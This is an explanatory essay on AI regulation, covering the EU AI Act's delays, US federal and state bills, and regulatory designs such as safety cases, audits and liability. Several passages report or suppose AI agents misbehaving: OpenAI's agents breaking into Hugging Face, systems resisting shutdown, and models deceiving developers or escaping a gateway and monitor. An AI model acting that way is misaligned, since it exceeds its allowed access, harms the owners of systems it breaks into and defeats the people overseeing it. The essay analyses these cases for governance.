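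Both sides can be right, because most regulations are routine and nobody challenges them. Industries sue over safety rules that cost them a lot of money, and binding rules for frontier AI would be among them. Counting published regulations also misses those that an agency never proposed because it expected to lose. But agencies can move quickly when a statute allows it, as the 180-day procedure for new crib standards shows.

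### The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented case of a legislature trying to keep up with AI. EU statutes often enter into force well before anyone has to obey them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that lawyers call a provision "applicable" once a regulator can enforce it. Most of the dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, and others from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline 13 March* (2024), White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

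| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| December 6, 2022 | The Council, which represents national governments, agrees its position |
| June 14, 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position |
| December 9, 2023 | The Council and Parliament reach a provisional agreement |
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring start to apply |
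| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models start to apply |
| November 19, 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act |
| July 27, 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models; duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due |
| December 2, 2026 | A new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent starts to apply |
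| December 2, 2027 | New date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software |
| August 2, 2028 | New date for high-risk systems built into products, such as medical devices |

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act classified AI systems by the risk of their uses. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later. The Council and Parliament had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025).

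The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the later delay to missing technical standards and the late creation of national authorities. In May 2023 the Commission had asked two European standards bodies for standards that would tell firms how to meet the high-risk duties. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard.

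Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only given itself more time, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding. The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A firm that launches recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design to private employers for years without complying.

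### How many doublings fit into the delay?

These dates can be compared with one measure of AI progress, METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks AI models can do. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/196) over d days.

| What starts to apply | Days since the proposal | Doublings | Time horizon multiplied by |
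|---|---|---|---|
| First bans, February 2025 | 1,383 | 7.1 | 130 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | 1,564 | 8.0 | 250 |
| Stand-alone high-risk duties, original date | 1,929 | 9.8 | 920 |
| Stand-alone high-risk duties, December 2027 | 2,416 | 12.3 | 5,100 |
| High-risk duties for products, August 2028 | 2,660 | 13.6 | 12,200 |

The Omnibus postponed the stand-alone duties by 487 days, enough time for about two and a half doublings at this rate. METR's estimate for the period since 2024 alone was one doubling every 89 days, which would mean five and a half doublings during the postponement.

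The calculation shows that the Commission's drafters could not have studied systems like those that inspectors will meet in 2027. This is a good reason to distrust any provision that depends on what AI could do in 2021. However, the last two rows assume that the trend continues, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model that can do tasks 5,000 times as long is also not 5,000 times as dangerous. Time horizons mainly measure success at software work, and recruitment software may improve at a quite different rate.

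A doubling does not necessarily make a rule out of date, either. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine makes as much sense for a powerful chatbot as for a weak one. Judging by the Act's history, a better measure of obsolescence is how often legislators had to add something they had not foreseen. They did so at least twice, when they added the chapter on general-purpose models and, while negotiating the Omnibus, the ban on sexual images. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 months for the original Act.

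### The United States in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law. The most ambitious attempt, the Great American AI Act, began on June 4 as a 269-page draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. According to AI Central's *Passing The Buck*, Democrats objected that this took too much power from the states, while Republicans and industry groups wanted it to take more.

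The sponsors split up the draft because it covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees would have had to consider it. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that eleven of the resulting bills passed the House Science Committee in July, but that none had reached the full House by mid-September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process". The safety provisions went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which he and Trahan introduced on July 23.

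On November 19, Trahan outlined a new version that would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The full text was still unpublished ten days later.

States have been quicker. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single national law, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI. But laws passed quickly have not always lasted. Colorado passed a broad AI statute in 2024 and replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026.

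When the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, the Senate's procedure for blocking a vote. If President Trump vetoes the bill, overriding him takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to survive a veto.

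Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the non-profit 80,000 Hours who favours strong AI laws, thinks it is probably possible to win over 60 senators but hard to override a veto. He expects more from modest bipartisan measures, such as compulsory incident reports, and from provisions attached to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Rivalry between committees could slow even these. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

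### Does the law need to change as fast as the technology?

Some laws stay current without amendment. Fraud is illegal whether the swindler uses a letter or an AI agent, and negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, covers dangers that no legislator imagined. In 1928, two coal barges sank in a storm off New Jersey after their tugs, which had no working radios, missed the weather warnings. No statute required tugs to carry radio receivers, and most owners did not supply them. A federal appeals court still held the tugs' owners responsible in 1932, because receivers had become so cheap and reliable that a careful owner would have provided them.

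But the ruling came four years after the storm, and it helped the cargo's owners only because the tugs' owners could be identified and could pay. The European Commission's *AI Act* page argues that existing law is "insufficient" for AI partly because people often cannot find out why a system made a decision. A rejected job applicant may have a good discrimination claim but no way to prove it. General duties keep the law's wording up to date, but they do not supply the records and tests people need to enforce it.

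A legislature can also leave technical detail to an agency, which can change it without a new statute. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. Congress was still circulating drafts on the same subject. The agency was faster than Congress but still slow, since the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022. The AI Act is stronger evidence that delegation doesn't always save time, because the legislature finished its work and the bodies responsible for the technical detail caused the delay. Delegation speeds up the law only if those bodies have enough staff and know what to write.

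Rules for the system itself could change even faster, because a developer can give new instructions within hours to every copy of a model it runs. But someone must first decide what those instructions should be, and if a legislature has to decide, the rules will change no faster than other laws.

Some people also defend slow lawmaking. If the EU had enacted the Commission's text within a year, its new AI law would have had no chapter on general-purpose models. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and many members had little time to read it. Delay gives critics time to find mistakes, but it helps only if people use that time to learn something. Wiblin expects another serious AI incident to create a sudden demand for action, and wants experts to draft good legislation beforehand. This would keep some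 of the benefit of deliberation without requiring Congress to deliberate during an emergency.

### Slowing the technology instead

All these replies treat the speed of AI progress as fixed, but law can change that too. Compulsory approval already slows the release of new medicines and aircraft. If a law had made METR's doubling time twice as long from 2021, there would be about six doublings by December 2027 instead of twelve.

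Several proposals from 2026 would deliberately slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for a joint slowdown by the industry, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and cooperation between countries. Bills in Congress would compel companies to slow down. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until Congress set up an agency to protect the public. The original FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

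The two bills deal with Collingridge's dilemma differently. A general pause does not require officials to know which model is dangerous, but it also stops harmless work. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is more selective, but would fail if the danger were hidden or officials recognised it too late.

A law that pauses AI development must also define which systems it covers. The superintelligence bill's criteria include whether a system can speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face two months before the bill appeared, so the ban could cover existing models if meeting one criterion were enough. If a system had to meet all of them, developers could argue that theirs did not meet one.

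Wiblin argues for slowing AI development while models are around human level, so that developers have time to test them and improve their safety methods. Without that time, he thinks developers will more likely than not produce superintelligent systems that hide harmful aims. That probability is his own judgement, and many people who accept a lower one would still think a delay worthwhile. The usual objection in Congress is that China would catch up. That objection is stronger against a long American pause than against a short one, or one that both countries could verify.

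Slowing AI by law would give legislators and safety researchers more time, but the law would first have to get past the same committees, filibuster and veto as any other bill. A temporary freeze on state laws could make the problem worse while it lasts. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who opposes the three-year version, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). At METR's two rates, three years contain between five and a half and twelve doublings. To limit the harm from outdated rules, the June draft's audit and transparency duties would have expired along with the freeze after three years, unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). An expiry date forces legislators to look at a law again, but if they cannot agree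 on a replacement, developers are left with no federal duties.

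## Which forms of regulation depend less on detailed rules?

Detailed rules go out of date, and firms can search them for loopholes. Legislatures have therefore tried laws that specify less, for example by setting only the required result or by making each firm write its own rules. These laws are easier to draft, but officials still have to judge whether a firm has done enough.

### Fixing the result

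A performance-based rule sets an outcome and lets the firm choose how to reach it. Under the American acid rain programme, which began in 1995, a power plant had to hold a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emitted. The government limited the number of permits, and plants could trade them. An owner could fit equipment to clean the smoke, burn cleaner coal or buy more permits. Instruments in the chimneys measured the gas continuously, so officials did not need to know how a plant had cut its emissions. Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins reported in 2013 that power plants' emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, while coal-fired generation rose by 25%. Cheaper rail transport for low-sulphur coal explains part of the fall.

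New Zealand had a much worse experience when it replaced detailed building rules with general requirements in 1991. One requirement was that walls keep out water that could damage the building. Builders adopted new kinds of cladding, often over untreated timber. Inspectors could not tell from the plans whether a wall would leak, and the rot took years to appear. In 2009 consultants working for the government estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected and that the total cost would be NZ$11.3 billion.

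A performance-based rule works best when officials can measure the result soon and cheaply. In AI, it would suit an assistant that handles payments, since customers notice missing money. It would do little to prevent a catastrophe, because the regulator wouldn't learn of the developer's violation until the catastrophe happened.

### Making firms write their own rules

When officials cannot measure the result, they can check how a firm manages its risks. Under this approach, the law requires the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and keep records showing that it followed the plan. A meat processor, for example, has to work out where bacteria could survive, set a minimum cooking temperature and log the temperature of each batch. An inspector can then read the plan and the log without testing every product. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, who analysed the approach in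 *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), think it is most useful where firms differ too much for one set of rules and the results are hard to measure.

In 2007, Lori Bennear tested whether requiring factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals lowers their releases. Factories in the 14 American states with this requirement cut their releases by about 30% more than factories elsewhere, although at least one state, Massachusetts, did not make them carry out their plans. The difference faded after about six years, and the figures came from the factories' own reports.

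A firm can also write a plan that nobody intends to use. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, American officials had approved BP's oil spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico. It listed walruses among the animals at risk, though none live there, and named as an expert a scientist who had died in 2005.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies management-based regulation to frontier AI. Only developers above its compute threshold with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework for managing catastrophic risks. The statute defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, prevents theft of its models and handles models that get around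 oversight inside the company.

The statute does not specify how much risk is acceptable or which safeguards are good enough. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. For example, a company that misses a week of safeguard testing breaks the law if it promised weekly tests, but probably not if it promised to test "regularly". The fine is up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company covered.

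Under SB 53, officials depend on reports from developers and employees because the law does not set up any inspections. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities, but only if their jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower protection.

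Other states have copied the framework duty. The version of New York's RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate uses almost the same words, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as modelled on both.

### Making the firm argue that its system is safe

A stricter regulator can require a firm to submit a safety case before it operates, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to identify what could go wrong on its own platform and explain why its precautions are adequate, and the platform can't operate until the regulator accepts the case.

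Requiring a safety case removes the need for a rule about every valve and puts the burden of uncertainty on the operator. If nobody knows whether a design is safe, the operator cannot start. Britain has not had another offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but such disasters were already rare, so this is weak evidence that safety cases prevent them.

The main weakness of a safety case is that its author wants to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a fuel fire destroyed a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had recently finished a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the danger and left about 40% of the identified hazards unresolved. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown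 for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines a management plan with something close to a safety case. Developers that sign its chapter on safety and security write a framework for assessing risks. When they release a model, they also give the AI Office a report justifying the decision. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a developer that does not sign still has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. The developer proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing the model. Officials can examine the report's argument, but they have less power over a release than the British regulator has over an oil platform.

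Requiring a full licence for frontier models would give regulators the kind of power that drug regulators have over medicines. But it could stop every release until developers had an accepted way to show that a general-purpose model is safe.

### Making firms pay for harm

Liability requires officials to know even less in advance. A legislature can make developers pay for the damage they cause and let them decide which precautions are worthwhile. If damage occurs, a court has to establish what happened, who caused it and, under a negligence rule, whether the developer took reasonable care.

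Traffic law provides some evidence on whether liability makes people more careful. Several American states have limited drivers' liability to each other and required each driver's own insurer to pay for injuries. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that these limits led to more traffic deaths and that deaths rose when more drivers had insurance. Paul Heaton and Eric Helland later found no clear effect from the limits. Liability may therefore encourage care, but insurance can weaken the effect unless insurers charge careless customers more.

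Liability gives firms too little reason to be careful when the possible damage exceeds what they can pay. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. A company worth $50 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year. It would save money by not spending $100 million a year on a safeguard that eliminated the risk.

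Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims and give insurers a reason to check developers' precautions. But insurers base prices on past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly and to require frontier AI companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for these risks.

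The new state AI laws give private parties few new grounds to sue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only the attorney general can enforce them in California, New York and Illinois. Victims can still sue for negligence under older law, and California's SB 53 expressly leaves other legal duties in place.

### Starting with persuasion

A law can also leave officials to decide how to respond to each firm. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed such a system in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The regulator starts with persuasion. If the firm does not improve, the regulator issues a warning, then imposes a fine, then brings criminal charges, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. When the firm cooperates, the regulator returns to milder measures. Ayres and Braithwaite expected most firms to cooperate early because the firms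 would know that refusing led to harsher penalties.

Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker tested these ideas in 2009 with Australian firms that had faced investigations under competition law. They found mixed support, with some small improvements in how firms behaved or viewed the regulator. The test was limited because the firms described their own behaviour and the competition authority had not set out to run an experiment.

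Responsive regulation depends on repeated contact. An inspector who visits a nursing home several times can see whether a warning worked. If an AI developer's first serious violation could be a catastrophe, the regulator cannot wait to see how the developer responds to persuasion. The threat of the most severe penalty must also be believable. SB 53 allows only a lawsuit for a fine of up to $1 million per violation, while the export controls that made Anthropic suspend its newest models in June 2026 were drastic and followed no milder step. An effective AI regulator would need powers between these extremes, such as ordering more tests or delaying a release.

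### Supervisors assigned to one firm

Bank regulators use discretion continuously. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest banking groups. Supervisors read internal reports, attend meetings and can ask for almost any document. In 2025 the legal scholar Peter Wills proposed a similar system for frontier AI, in which supervisors could delay, modify or reverse a model's release. They would mainly check how well a company manages its own risks and investigate further when something looked wrong. A company would find this system harder to game than a fixed report because it could not predict every question.

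An accidental drop in the supervision of savings banks provides good evidence that supervision matters. In 1983 the federal office that supervised savings banks in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff refused to move, and the number of examinations fell sharply. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in 2021 that savings banks in the region took more risks after the move than similar banks elsewhere, and that more of them failed. The oil slump of 1986 hit the same region and may have caused some of the failures, so the increase in risk-taking is the stronger evidence.

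Supervisors can also see a problem and fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had been too slow to force the bank to fix its problems. Close contact with firms also increases the risk of capture, and because supervisors promise confidentiality, outsiders cannot easily judge whether they are too lenient. Regulators try to limit capture by moving supervisors between firms every few years and making them wait before working for a firm they supervised.

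New York has come closest to creating such a supervisor for AI. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets up an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's powers to write and enforce regulations as broad. The office could use these powers to require more of developers than the statute does, but the powers alone do not put a supervisory team inside each company.

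### Licensed private verifiers

Governments that cannot hire enough specialists could license private firms to regulate for them. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their version "regulatory markets". The government sets the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve them. Every AI developer must choose and pay one of these regulators, which writes detailed requirements and checks compliance. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to deliver the outcomes.

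Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. This risk can be serious, as it was with credit rating agencies, which banks paid to assess their securities. Moody's, one such agency, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its highest rating in 2006.

The Indian state of Gujarat required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a change to this system in an experiment on 473 factories, and published the results in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements.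 These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment does not show which of these changes mattered most, but it gives strong reason to worry about laws that let a firm choose and pay its auditor. Illinois has such a law, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year from January 1, 2028, to audit whether they comply with the state's rules on AI frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). Under an earlier version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that this happens on its premises. That version also prohibits the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits fees that depend on the result. It requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted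 copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

These safeguards would not have prevented the problem in Gujarat, because an auditor whose fee is fixed this year can still want next year's contract. The audit is also narrower than Hadfield and Clark's proposal. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework and examines the developer's internal controls, but a developer with a weak framework could pass.

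California has adopted two laws on private assessors. One, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risks. The state may suspend an organization for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor work. Developers do not have to hire one, and the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the system voluntary.

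Earlier versions of SB 813 offered certified developers more legal protection. One would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage, and a later one would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The final law only makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This protects victims when a certificate is issued carelessly, but also gives developers less reason to seek one.

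The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. Under the text published by CalMatters, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws after January 1, 2029, must be registered with the state. Auditors may not assess their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who had an important role at the company in the subject being audited during the previous 12 months. They must disclose any gaps in the evidence they received and keep their records for ten years. The California Senate Appropriations Committee estimated in *AB 1405* (2025), its analysis of an earlier version, that the law would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. Neither law stops the developer from choosing and paying the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want research into other ways to pay auditors.

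### An industry body like FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in 2026 that an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversee AI companies. American stockbrokers fund FINRA, which writes rules for them, examines their firms and can fine or ban them from the business. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft praised the proposal, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

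FINRA can hire specialists without government money and update its rules without an act of Congress. But as Ramzanali and Lenhart point out, it also enforces federal securities laws built up over nearly a century, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve its rules. Frontier AI has no comparable federal law for an industry body to enforce. Better Markets, a campaigning group, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with this support. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in 2019 that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Their study was possible partly because FINRA publishes advisers' records, and an AI body could do the same for developers.

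A bill that Anthropic drafted and privately showed to lawmakers drew similar criticism after it leaked. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the bill would have let companies pay the evaluators of their models and would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reports. Critics also thought it made dangerous models too hard to block. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, has even less legal backing. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists it among the administration's voluntary safeguards. Ignoring it would break no law, though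 the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that falsely told customers it was complying. The Accord could still prepare companies for a later law by getting them used to outside auditors.

### One duty under three designs

Suppose a legislature wants AI developers to stop their agents from entering other people's computers without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. In each version of the law below, the duty falls on the developer.

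| Design | What the law requires | What the regulator must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Performance-based | Pay $10 million for each outside system that an agent enters without permission | Whether a break-in happened and whose agent did it |
| Management-based | Write a plan for isolating agents and recording their actions, and follow it | Whether the plan is good enough and the developer followed it |
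| Safety case | Show before each type of test that the agents cannot get out | Whether the argument is sound and covers every way out |

The performance-based version needs only one sentence, although courts would still have to decide whether an agent that scrapes a website against its terms has "permission" to enter. It also lets developers choose any safeguard that works. But if officials traced only one break-in in five, a safeguard that costs $50 million and prevents ten break-ins would save the developer only $20 million in expected fines, compared with $100 million if officials traced all ten. The legislature could multiply the fine by five, but a company that had never been caught might still think it could avoid paying.

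The management-based version gives officials something to inspect before a break-in. If the plan includes a daily staff review of the agents' messages, an inspector can ask for the review records. Reading the plan would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the isolation failed, because someone had to test the isolation or look at the traffic.

SB 53 uses this design but would cover such a break-in only partly. The framework has to address catastrophic risks, and the attack on Hugging Face killed no one and caused far less than $1 billion in reported damage. The statute's clause on "unauthorized access" covers people getting into the developer's own model, and applies only if someone is injured or killed. The developer would have to report the attack if its model had used deception against it to evade its monitoring, in a way that clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe. Otherwise, the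 developer would probably not have to report it to the state. Illinois's earlier text shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours but defines an incident in the same way.

In a safety case, the developer might argue that agents can reach the internet only through a gateway that blocks unapproved addresses, and that a separate monitor will stop the test if the gateway fails. Suppose the gateway has a one in 100 chance of failing during a test, and the monitor has a one in 20 chance of missing the failure. If these failures are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is one in 2,000. But if the gateway and the monitor rely on the same faulty list of approved addresses, one mistake could make both fail, and the chance could be as high as one in 100. A reviewer who checked each one separately would miss the shared weakness.

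The developer would also have to make a new case when it gave the agents new tools, which could delay many harmless tests. A regulator could accept one case for a class of similar tests, but would then have to judge which tests were similar enough.

These designs can work together. A developer could submit a safety case for its most dangerous tests, follow a management plan for the rest and pay a fine for any break-in. Supervisors who read the agents' records during the year could find failures that the safety case did not cover, and their reports would make the fine harder to avoid. The law could still be short. Most of the cost would be employing people who understood the network well enough to find an escape route from it before an agent did.
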